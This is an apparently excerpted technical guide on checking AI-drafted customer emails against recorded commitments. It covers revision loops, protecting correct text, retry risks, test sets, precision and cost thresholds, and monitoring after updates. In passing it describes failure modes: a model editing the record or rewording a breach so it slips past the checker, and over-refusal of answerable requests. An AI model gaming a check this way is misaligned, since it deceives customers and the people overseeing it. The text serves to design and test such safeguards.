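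Sometimes the draft is right and the record is out of date. Suppose the customer accepted 39 euros from 1 December in an email that the extractor missed. A draft quoting 39 euros for December then conflicts with C1. The model can cite the email, a person can confirm the change, and the checker can run again on the corrected record. The model should never edit the record to resolve a conflict, since that would be the easiest way to get any draft past the checker.

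A person has to take over when none of these repairs is available, for example when the manufacturer has made two promises and cannot keep both. A person also has to take over when the two sides interpret an entry differently.

### How well a single rewrite works

*Empty Commitments*, by Tang and colleagues, provides the closest measurement of such a loop. It studies promises that a chatbot cannot keep. Its checker compares a reply with what the system can do, while a commitment check compares it with what the two sides have agreed. The step after the check is much the same in both cases.

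The test has 293 requests that invite a promise, such as "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning." Four open-weight models with 8 to 14 billion parameters answered each request in five setups. One setup had no tools and another had basic tools such as a calculator. The other three each added one way to act later: a scheduler, a memory that lasts between conversations, or a ticket system for passing work to people.

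The model rewrote each flagged reply once, with instructions to remove any promise or claim that no tool call supported, state plainly what it could not do, and keep everything that was correct and useful. About 29% of replies needed a rewrite.

Without tools, rewriting lowered the failure rate by 42.5 percentage points, to about 3%. With a scheduler, it lowered the rate by 12.5 points, from 14.8% to about 2%. Replies to requests to remember something were the hardest to repair. Without tools, 14% of them still failed after rewriting, compared with 2% or less of replies to every other kind of request.

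The main drawback was over-refusal, or declining requests the system could have met. It rose by 0.8 points with the scheduler and 5.0 points with the memory. When there were no tools, a prompt instruction that stated what the models could do and forbade unsupported promises reduced failures almost as much as rewriting did. With the scheduler, it reduced failures by only 4.4 points and raised over-refusal by 8.8 points.

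Rewriting a draft doesn't change the tool calls. If a draft contains a promise of a reminder that the model never scheduled, rewriting can remove the promise but can't schedule the reminder. The user gets an honest reply but no reminder, which probably explains some of the over-refusal.

Two people labelled 300 replies to test the checker, including 100 that they both read. Against these labels, the checker had a recall of 0.92 and a precision (the share of flagged replies that were failures) of 0.69. Its typical mistake was to flag a reply that the labellers read as an honest refusal or a clarifying question. The precision would differ in ordinary use, because Tang and colleagues chose half of the sample from replies in which the software had found a promise or a false claim.

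The same checker also evaluated the rewrites, so any rewrite with an empty promise that it missed was counted as a success. The human labels don't correct for this because they cover replies from before the rewriting. The true improvement is probably smaller than the reported drop of 42.5 points, but missed promises are unlikely to explain the whole drop.

Drafts from stronger models also need fewer repairs. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol failed in only 4.4% of replies without tools, although it also judged the replies.

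### Protecting what was already right

A revision can introduce errors into parts of a draft that were correct. While fixing a price, the model might change "left the warehouse this morning" to "will leave the warehouse shortly", which would make the email wrong about the shipment.

*ContextGuard* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a revision method designed around this problem. The model writes a draft and then sorts its own work into four lists: requirements it has met, facts it has used correctly, things it may have missed, and things that may be wrong. The first two lists form a lock set and the last two form a fix set. Other checks, such as one for the required format, add items to both sets. The model then revises the draft once, with instructions to fix only the items in the fix set and not to "modify, delete, contradict, or weaken" anything in the lock set.

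Jin and colleagues tested this on CL-Bench, a set of 1,899 tasks with long instructions. Each task has 16.6 requirements on average and counts as solved only if the answer meets all of them, so one careless change can undo a good repair. The table shows the results for a small Qwen model. A task is "broken" if the model's ordinary first answer solved it but the final answer did not. The figure of 58 follows from the other published counts.

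| Method | Tasks solved | Newly solved | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer, no revision | 183 | – | – |
| Plain self-revision | 199 | 74 | 58 |
| ContextGuard without the lock set | 203 | 108 | 88 |
| ContextGuard | 263 | 140 | 60 |

Removing the lock set raised the number of broken tasks from 60 to 88, which is good evidence that a model needs to be told what to leave unchanged. But even with the lock set, ContextGuard broke about as many tasks as plain self-revision. It did better overall because it repaired almost twice as many.

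The lock set also had only a small effect on single requirements. Among the requirements that the first answer met, 9.3% were no longer met after ContextGuard's revision, compared with 9.5% without the lock set. Some of this loss may not come from revision, because ContextGuard starts from a new draft with an extra reminder in the prompt, and the model that graded the answers was not perfectly consistent.

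An instruction to preserve something is therefore weak protection. For an email, ordinary code can do better by checking whether the three protected sentences still appear word for word. If they don't, the system can restore them, provided the email still reads properly.

ContextGuard also compares the revision with the draft and returns the draft if the revision is much shorter, has lost protected content or has a damaged structure. A commitment check can make the same comparison, but it can't return the draft, because the draft breaks a commitment. If the revision fails the comparison, the system has to revise again or use a fallback reply.

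The lock set has another weakness for this purpose because the model decides what goes into it. A model that has misread C1 could list the price of 43 euros as a confirmed fact. The checker should supply the list of protected sentences and include only those it has compared with the record.

### When a revision does more harm than good

Some flagged drafts are compatible with the record, and revising these can only leave them the same or make them worse. If the checker wrongly flags draft D, the model may change a request for release from the old price into a confirmation of it, and the customer never learns that the manufacturer wanted to renegotiate.

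Hegde (2026), in *Detection Is Not Enough*, works out when a flag is worth acting on. Let π be the checker's precision, R the share of bad drafts that a revision repairs, and D the share of good drafts that it damages. For every flagged draft, revision repairs πR on average and damages (1 − π)D. It helps overall only if the first number is larger, which means

π > D / (R + D)

Suppose revision repairs 80% of real breaches and spoils 20% of good drafts. The checker's precision must then exceed 0.20 for revision to repair more drafts than it spoils, and a precision of 0.69 is well above that. If revision repairs only 10% of breaches, the threshold rises to 0.67. The formula gives repaired and spoiled drafts equal weight. For a price agreement, sending a letter that breaks the agreement is usually worse than sending an awkward one, so a builder could accept a lower precision.

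Hegde tested this with LLaMA-2-7B, a weak model from 2023, on school mathematics problems. One detector flagged wrong solutions with a precision of 87.6%, but a second attempt repaired only about 12% of them, and no retry policy improved accuracy significantly. Hegde estimated that even a perfect detector with the same number of retries would have added only 66 correct answers on the 1,319 questions.

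A commitment check should do much better on draft A than the mathematics model did, because the model gets the right price from the report, while the mathematics model had to solve the problem again. The mathematics result is more relevant to C2 and the plan to ship all of November's orders on the 30th. If the warehouse has already made that plan, no wording can make the email both true and compatible with C2.

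### Why repeated attempts favour drafts that the checker misreads

If the first revision fails, the obvious response is to try again. Every attempt gives the checker another chance to catch the breach, but also another chance to miss it. Suppose that each version keeps the breach and that the checker misses it with probability m. If the misses are independent, the chance that a breach passes within k attempts is

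1 − (1 − m)^k

| Chance of a miss, m | 1 attempt | 2 attempts | 3 attempts | 5 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5% | 10% | 14% | 23% |
| 0.24 | 24% | 42% | 56% | 75% |

The two values of m match results from Panda's TWIST, where Claude missed 5% of contradicting drafts when given the full transcript and Gemini missed 24% when given retrieved messages. At the 24% rate, if a model repeats the breach in every draft, the checker is more likely than not to miss it at least once in three attempts.

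The formula assumes the worst about the model. Usually some of the new versions will be compatible with the record. Let c be the chance that a new version is compatible, and t the chance that the checker lets a compatible version through. The share of passed versions that are compatible is then

ct / (ct + (1 − c)m)

In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) derives this share as a ceiling on success when a system keeps trying until a version passes. With t = 0.95 and m = 0.24, 97% of passing emails are compatible if the model gets nine versions in ten right, and 31% are if it gets one in ten right. More attempts make it more likely that a version passes, but they don't raise these percentages.

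A long series of failures suggests that the case is hard. Easy cases pass early, so the drafts that pass late come mostly from cases in which c is low. In *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), Rao, Yu and colleagues grouped mathematics problems by how many attempts a model needed before an automatic verifier accepted an answer. Human experts then marked a sample of the accepted answers and found 28% of them wrong when the model had needed two attempts, 35% for three or four, and 49% for five to eight.

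Two language models that marked the same kind of sample found far fewer errors, at most 24% even in the hardest group. A builder who uses a model to count the bad drafts that get through on later attempts may therefore undercount them.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) had already described this pattern in programs that pass their tests but contain hidden bugs. Once the researchers counted the harm from such bugs, further attempts soon helped less and then made results worse.

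#### Whether the misses are independent

The retry formula assumes that checks are independent, but real misses probably aren't. One miss can make another more or less likely.

A checker that doesn't count surcharges as part of the price will pass draft C every time. Suppose it always misses the same 24% of breaches, however the model words them, and always catches the rest. The chance that a breach passes is then 24% whether the model makes one attempt or five, so the formula overstates the risk of retrying. Iyengar's data show that errors can cluster strongly. Of 11,015 wrong answers to mathematics problems, a third passed at least six of eight judge models.

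On the other hand, each revision responds to a report on the previous one. After the checker has flagged "the unit price is 43 euros", the model is less likely to write that again and more likely to write something like draft C. If the checker misses 5% of plain breaches and 24% of reworded ones, and the model switches to rewording after the first attempt, the chance of a breach passing within three attempts is

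1 − 0.95 × 0.76 × 0.76 ≈ 45%

The formula with m = 0.05 gives 14%. No study seems to have measured which effect is larger for letters and commitments, so the table above is best read as a warning rather than a forecast.

*Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes repeating the check on one draft from checking several drafts. Independent checks of the same answer can make a verifier more reliable, while drawing new answers is only a search for one that passes. But repeated checks by a language model are not independent. When Iyengar replaced one judge call with a majority vote of nine, the judges accepted 53% of the wrong mathematics answers instead of 51%. On difficult science questions, the same change reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter. Whether repeated checks help therefore has to be tested for each task.

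### Rewrites that alter only the wording

A model that receives the conflicting words may remove those words and keep the price increase. Draft A could become any of these:

- "From 1 November an energy surcharge of 3 euros a unit applies."
- "The unit price stays at 40 euros. Orders from November include a handling fee."
- "From November we will invoice at current rates."

The report's reason should therefore describe the outcome that has to change, as the table for draft A does. "The customer would pay 43 euros" also rules out adding the surcharge, while "Do not say that the unit price is 43 euros" could easily lead to it.

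The system can also compare what the customer would pay under the new version and under the first draft. The checker has already found that draft A would have made the customer pay 43 euros for a P-20 ordered in November, so it only needs the total under the new version.

The answer for the surcharge is 43 euros, so the system can reject the rewrite even if the ordinary check labels it neutral. The answer for the handling fee and the "current rates" is "cannot tell", which should also stop the email. This comparison catches only breaches that the checker found in the first draft, so the full check still has to run.

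A cosmetic repair is more troubling when it corrects the email but the breach goes ahead anyway. Suppose the model wrote 43 euros because someone had already entered that price in the billing system. The revised email promises 40 euros, and in November the customer receives an invoice for 43. The check has then made matters worse, because the first draft would at least have warned the customer. Tang and colleagues' rewrites had the same limit, since they changed only the reply and not the action behind it.

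Before revising a draft, the system should look for the source of the conflicting statement. If draft A took its price from the billing system, someone has to correct the billing entry as well as the email. If the warehouse does plan to ship everything on the 30th, the case should go to a person, who can change the plan or ask the customer for more time.

### How many attempts to allow

A limit of two revisions seems reasonable for most correspondence, although no experiment has established the best number for this task. Jin and colleagues allowed only one, partly to keep errors from accumulating.

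The decision to revise again should depend as much on why a revision failed as on how many have failed. If the first revision fixes the price but offers a phone call that breaks C3, a second revision makes sense because the mistake is a new one. If the second version conflicts with C1 again, the model has probably misunderstood the agreement or is following another instruction, such as a new price list in its prompt. Another attempt is then more likely to produce an email that the checker wrongly passes than a good one, so a person should look at it.

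A draft that passes after an earlier failure should get a stricter check than one that passes the first time. The system could send it to a second checker, or have code compare every amount and date in it with the record. The system should not tell the model how close a failed version came to passing, because a score would help the model find wording that the checker accepts.

A checker that reads a revised email should get the same question as before, with "no conflict" as an acceptable answer. If it is told to find what is still wrong, it will probably find something, and the loop may never end. In *More Rounds, More Noise* (2026), a model reviewed the same work twice and had to look for new errors the second time. Findings per item rose by 63%, but the real errors among them rose by only 15%, and false findings rose from 5.23 to 8.47.

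### What to send when no revision passes

The system still owes the customer an answer when it reaches the limit. It should not send the version with the fewest conflicts, since one broken promise is enough to cause harm. There are usually safer replies:

| Situation | Reply | What the system does first |
|---|---|---|
| The record answers the question and nobody disputes the entry | "Under our agreement of March, the P-20's unit price is 40 euros for orders placed until 31 December." | Code fills in a fixed template from C1. |
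| Only one passage keeps failing | "Your October order left the warehouse this morning. I have passed your question about prices to our sales team." | It removes the passage and opens a ticket for the sales team. |
| The whole draft is doubtful | "We have received your question about prices." | It alerts a person. |

The first reply is best for draft A because it gives the customer what they asked for and the model doesn't have to write anything. It is unsuitable if the failures suggest that C1 itself is wrong.

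The second reply is true only if the ticket exists. Fallback messages often make promises on behalf of other people, such as "A colleague will get back to you shortly." When Tang and colleagues had models play a utility company's support agent without tools, 27.3% of the models' promises were empty because they relied on a colleague or team that the model had no way to contact. This kind of failure disappeared when the models had a ticket system. The system should open the ticket and receive confirmation before it sends the sentence about it.

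A fallback reply can also be too cautious. "We are unable to discuss prices" doesn't contradict the record, but it refuses a question the system could answer from C1, and it may alarm a customer with a fixed-price agreement. If a builder reports only breaches, the check will look better the more replies it blocks. The builder should therefore also report the number of overcautious replies, as Tang and colleagues reported over-refusals alongside failures.

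Someone should write the fallback texts in advance and check them against the record's standing commitments. A template that offers a phone call, for instance, would break C3 every time the system used it.

The person who takes over needs the customer's message, every version of the draft with its verdict, and the full entry for C1. They also need to know how long they have to reply, which depends on any promise about response times in the record. The failed versions may show what caused the contradiction. If all three quote 43 euros, the cause is probably a price list or billing entry that nobody compared with the March agreement.

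## Testing the check and estimating its false alarms

Before using a check on real correspondence, a builder needs to know how many breaches it misses and how many good drafts it wrongly holds back. Other people's results are only a rough guide, because both numbers depend on the record, the customers and the exact prompt.

### Building a test set from real commitments

The best source of test items is the company's own record. For each of several dozen real entries, someone writes five drafts. These are the five for C2, the promise to deliver within five working days:

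| Kind of draft | Draft | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain contradiction | "Delivery now takes ten working days." | hold |
| Compatible paraphrase | "If you order on a Monday, the goods will reach you by the following Monday." | send |
| Reworded breach | "From November our lorry comes to your area on the first Monday of each month." | hold |
| Request for release | "We agreed on five working days. Would you accept ten for your November order?" | send |
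| Unrelated draft | "Your October invoice is attached." | send |

The sentence about the lorry mentions no deadline, but an order placed in mid-November would wait until December. A test set without such drafts would not reveal the check's failures when the wording changes.

Each item needs the information the live system would have, such as the order dates and the entry's history. It also helps to include some unclear drafts for which "cannot tell" is the right answer, since customers and colleagues write unclear emails. If a model writes the drafts, the builder should run the checker on them without the record, as Panda did, to see how well it can guess the right answers from style alone.

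Forty commitments produce 200 drafts, 40 of each kind, which is enough to find serious faults but not to measure small differences. If the checker catches 38 of 40 reworded breaches, the 95% interval for its recall runs from about 0.83 to 0.99. Even if it catches all 40, the true miss rate could be as high as 7.5%. This figure comes from the rule of thumb that when n trials produce no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 3/n.

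### Labelling and held-out items

Two people should label every draft without seeing the intended answer, the checker's verdict or each other's labels. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, show why one person is not enough. They studied a company's AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore, and two people independently looked for defects in 80 of its test conversations. The two agreed on 72 of them. Since most conversations had no defect, chance alone would have produced about 74% agreement, so kappa was much lower than the raw 90%:

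κ = (0.900 − 0.742) / (1 − 0.742) ≈ 0.61

In seven of the eight disagreements, one labeller had found a real defect that the other had missed, so the two labellers should discuss each disagreement with the record in front of them.

Models can help find doubtful items. Before the human labelling, Panda had three models label the 200 candidate drafts, and all three matched the intended answer on only 115. The two models that had not written the drafts agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.55, which is too low for them to replace human labellers.

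The builder then divides the items into a tuning set and a held-out set. All five drafts for one commitment should go into the same set, because they share names, dates and amounts. The builder adjusts the prompt and threshold on the tuning set, then scores the result once on the held-out set. In *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026), choosing a threshold on the same data used for scoring inflated the reported accuracy by 1.72 percentage points. Weeks of adjusting the prompt against the scoring data could easily inflate it more. If someone changes the prompt in response to a held-out failure, that item should move to the tuning set.

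Each kind of draft needs its own score, because a checker that misses every reworded breach but judges all other drafts correctly still gets 80% of this test set right.

### How many flags are right

Two-fifths of the test set are breaches, but real correspondence probably contains far fewer, so a smaller share of flags would be correct. Suppose the model writes 10,000 drafts, of which 2% contradict the record. A tenth of the others are hard negatives, such as draft D. The checker has a recall of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.95 on ordinary drafts and 0.92 on hard negatives. The last column repeats the calculation with 0.2% contradictions.

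| | 2% contradict | 0.2% contradict |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicting drafts | 200 | 20 |
| Contradicting drafts caught | 190 | 19 |
| Ordinary drafts flagged | 441 of 8,820 | 449 of 8,982 |
| Hard negatives flagged | 78 of 980 | 80 of 998 |
| All false alarms | 519 | 529 |
| Share of flags that are right | 27% | 3.5% |

The frequencies of contradictions and hard negatives are assumptions, and there seems to be no published count for business correspondence. The error rates match Claude's in TWIST when it had the full transcript. Such a large share of its flags were right in that test (36 of 44) because almost a quarter of the drafts were contradictions.

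In general, if b is the share of drafts that contradict the record, R the recall and F the share of compatible drafts flagged by mistake, then

precision = bR / (bR + (1 − b)F)

If 2% of drafts contradict a commitment, catching every contradiction would raise precision only from 27% to 28%. The checker flags 5.3% of compatible drafts, and it would have to flag fewer than 2% for half of its flags to be right.

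The same drop appears in practice. The checker from *Empty Commitments* had a precision of 0.69 on a sample chosen to contain many failures. When Tang and colleagues ran it on real chat logs from 2023 and 2024, people confirmed only 7 of the 49 empty commitments it flagged, or 14%. Rarity was part of the cause, but many of the false alarms were also promises inside a story or email that the user had asked the chatbot to write, and the benchmark had almost none of these.

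*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) calculates precision for tools that look for fabricated references in scientific papers. If 2% of references were fabricated, about 16% of the flags from the most precise independent tool would be correct, and it would still miss more than half of the fabrications. Precision also depends on the mix of harmless cases. At an attack rate of 2%, one detector of hijacked AI agents in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) had a precision of 11.7% with ordinary harmless cases and 3.9% with hard ones.

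A builder can estimate the frequency of contradictions by having people label a random sample of real drafts. At 2%, a sample of 500 would contain about ten. There is also a formula, borrowed from medical screening, which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies to language-model judges. If q is the share of drafts flagged and s the overall specificity,

b = (q + s − 1) / (R + s − 1)

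In the example, q is 0.0709 and s is 0.947, so the formula gives the correct 2%. But when contradictions are rare, a small error in the measured specificity changes the result a lot. If the builder had measured the specificity as 0.93, the formula would give 0.1% for the same number of flags. Zhang and colleagues point out that if the checker flags nothing, the formula gives zero or less, however many breaches there are.

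### Setting the threshold from the costs

A check with low precision can still be useful, depending on how the cost of a false alarm compares with the cost of a miss. The cost of a false alarm depends on what the system does when a draft is flagged. The amounts below are invented.

Suppose a breach that reaches the customer costs the manufacturer 100 euros on average, and an employee's second look at a draft costs 2 euros. If p is the probability that the draft breaks a commitment, the look is worthwhile when

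100p > 2, or p > 0.02

This assumes that the employee always decides correctly. If she recognises only 80% of breaches, the threshold rises to 0.025. People also find subtle errors hard to catch. In *Mitigating Fabrication in Multi-Stage LLM Pipelines for Hiring* (2026), a human reviewer caught every invented identity but missed about half of the plausible new claims and dropped qualifiers.

A flag that triggers an automatic rewrite needs no employee, but the rewrite may spoil a good draft. Take the same rates as in the earlier example, with 80% of breaches repaired and 20% of good drafts spoiled, and suppose that a spoiled draft costs 25 euros. A false alarm then costs 5 euros on average instead of 2, and a rewrite is worthwhile when

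80p > 5(1 − p), or p > 0.059

A spoiling rate of 20% is plausible. In one experiment in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026), forcing a small Llama model to revise its mathematics answers raised its accuracy by 25.5 percentage points but overturned 19.1% of its initially correct answers.

Applied to the 10,000 drafts, these amounts give the following total costs, if every breach that revision fails to repair goes out:

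| | 2% contradict | 0.2% contradict |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 20,000 euros | 2,000 euros |
| An employee looks at every flagged draft | about 2,400 euros | about 1,200 euros |
| The model rewrites every flagged draft | about 7,400 euros | about 3,100 euros |

When 0.2% of drafts contradict a commitment, automatic rewriting does more harm than having no check, although a second look is still worthwhile. It is sensible to rewrite automatically only when the checker is fairly sure, and to send doubtful drafts to a person. *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (2026) supports this restraint. In a test with 96 correct and 96 faulty proposals, limiting when a Qwen model could overrule a proposal saved eight correct proposals from damage but blocked two useful repairs.

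The rule depends on a real probability, and a model that reports "90% sure" may be right much less often. A safer method is to try a range of thresholds on the tuning set, weight each kind of draft by its expected frequency, and choose the threshold with the lowest total loss. *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026) chose thresholds this way for classifiers that sort support tickets, then tested the choice once on held-out tickets. If the checker returns only "conflict", "no conflict" and "cannot tell", the builder mainly has to decide how to handle "cannot tell".

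Employees may also review flagged drafts less carefully as the number of flags grows. If 0.2% of drafts contradict a commitment, only about one flag in 29 would be a real breach, and an employee might start approving drafts without reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its coding tool rejected 39% of the plans it presented for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests. Some of that gap may exist because most of the requests were harmless. Clearer evidence comes from *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), a report on an AI system that warns clinicians at Penda Health about possible errors. In testing, repeated and inappropriate red alerts led to alert fatigue, and engineers had to change the criteria that triggered them.

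### Testing each stage and then the whole loop

The loop prevents a breach only if every stage works, and testing the stages separately shows which one to improve. The success rates in this table are invented:

| Stage | Test material | What to count | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | old emails in which people have marked the promises | promises recorded with the correct fields | 0.95 |
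| Retrieval | test drafts and the full record | drafts for which the search returns the right entry | 0.90 |
| Comparison | test drafts with the right entry supplied | breaches detected | 0.95 |
| Revision | breaches that the checker has flagged | drafts repaired without a new error | 0.90 |

Multiplying the rates gives the share of breaches that the loop both catches and repairs:

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.90 ≈ 0.73

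Of 200 contradicting drafts, about 38 would go out without a flag, and another 16 would need a fallback reply or a person. The earlier estimate of 190 caught was optimistic because it was based on the assumption that every promise was in the record and reached the checker.

The same multiplication applies within a stage. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) points out that a rule gives the right result only if the program handles all of its conditions correctly. If a rule has ten conditions and the program handles each one correctly 98% of the time, it handles all ten correctly about 82% of the time.

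Multiplying the rates for each stage assumes that the errors are independent. If the same vague promises cause trouble at several stages, the loop lets through fewer breaches than the product suggests, because a draft that would fail at several stages still counts as only one failure. Each stage should also be tested for false alarms. The extractor may record promises that nobody made, and the revision test should include good drafts that the checker flagged by mistake, to measure how many of them revision spoils.

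A second check, run after a revision, may behave differently from the first. Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, had models check correct mathematics solutions with a completed round of checking and repair on another problem still in the conversation. Their false-alarm rate was 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points lower than when the conversation contained unrelated text of the same length instead. The models had become more lenient, with no sign that they were better at distinguishing correct solutions from incorrect ones, so they would probably also miss more errors. A builder can run the second check in a new conversation or measure its recall separately.

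Each stage of a check can score well even when the stages are not connected. In the coffee-ordering agent that Zhang and colleagues studied, a language model judged each conversation, and a gate decided whether it passed. In one batch of 100 conversations, the gate flagged none, but human review confirmed 23 defects. In a larger set of 220, the judge noted suspected bugs in 125, but none of these notes affected the gate, because the gate responded only to crashes and a few fixed conditions. The judge also had no category for errors in the order, so it filed 113 of 114 notes about the cart or the confirmation step under "brand voice".

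This is a company's preprint about software-generated test conversations, and a single analyst confirmed the 23 defects. But a commitment check could plausibly have the same fault, recording "conflict" in a log while the email still goes out. A test of the whole loop should feed drafts into a copy of the live system and count the wrong emails it would send.

### What to record and review in use

Besides each draft, its entries and the verdict, the log should contain any revision, the text sent, what an employee decided, and the versions of the model and prompt. Tang and colleagues stored every judgement with a hash of the prompt, a short code computed from the text that changes if any word does.

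When employees overrule a flag, they should choose a reason, such as a wrong entry, an outdated entry or a misread draft. A second person should review some of these decisions, since an employee in a hurry can overrule a correct flag. Complaints about broken promises reveal misses, but they arrive late, and many customers never complain. Employees should trace each complaint to the stage that failed. *PinSieve* (2026) describes a content-review system in commercial use that sorts its misses similarly, separating badly set scores from model errors and unclear policies.

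The builder also needs a sample of the drafts that passed. Under the assumed figures, with contradictions in 2% of drafts, only about one in 930 passed drafts is a missed breach, so a small random sample will usually contain none. Reviewers can look mainly at drafts that mention prices, dates or deliveries, but should include some others, because a commitment may not use the expected words. In Tang and colleagues' chat logs, about 14% of the turns that the detector flagged for an empty commitment contained none of the words used to search for promises.

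Reports from deployed customer-service systems describe parts of this routine, but none seems to give the recall and false alarms of a commitment check. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) sets support agents a target of critical errors in fewer than 5% of reviewed conversation segments. That would be too loose here, because a system that broke a promise in 2% of its emails could meet it without any check. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes a system in which cases for human review and tests come from records of real conversations, and developers replay stored cases before adopting an update.

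#### When the model or prompt changes

An update can change the number of false alarms even if the company keeps the same threshold. Kim and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.7 on the same references in May and September 2026, through a third-party service. Its false alarm rate rose from 7.2% to 15.4%, although the model's name stayed the same. In a smaller test, changing only the prompt's wording moved the rates of four models by 10 to 37 percentage points.

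A newer model may be stricter or more lenient than the one it replaces. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared how five pairs of model versions marked essays. Severity changed in all five pairs, but the direction and size of the change varied, even within one company's models.

Before updating the check, the builder should run the old and new versions on the same frozen test set and on some recent real drafts, and compare the verdicts one by one. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) explains that a model that scores higher overall can still fail on items its predecessor got right, so comparing averages is not enough. Newly missing a draft that contradicts a price promise may matter more than correcting ten false alarms.

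Some verdicts will change without any update, as in Weng and colleagues' reruns. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that two fixed versions of Claude Sonnet changed 3.6% and 5.2% of their verdicts on one benchmark when run again. At a rate of 4%, about 20 verdicts in a set of 500 would differ between two runs of the same checker. The builder should run each version several times and attribute a change to the update only if it recurs across runs.
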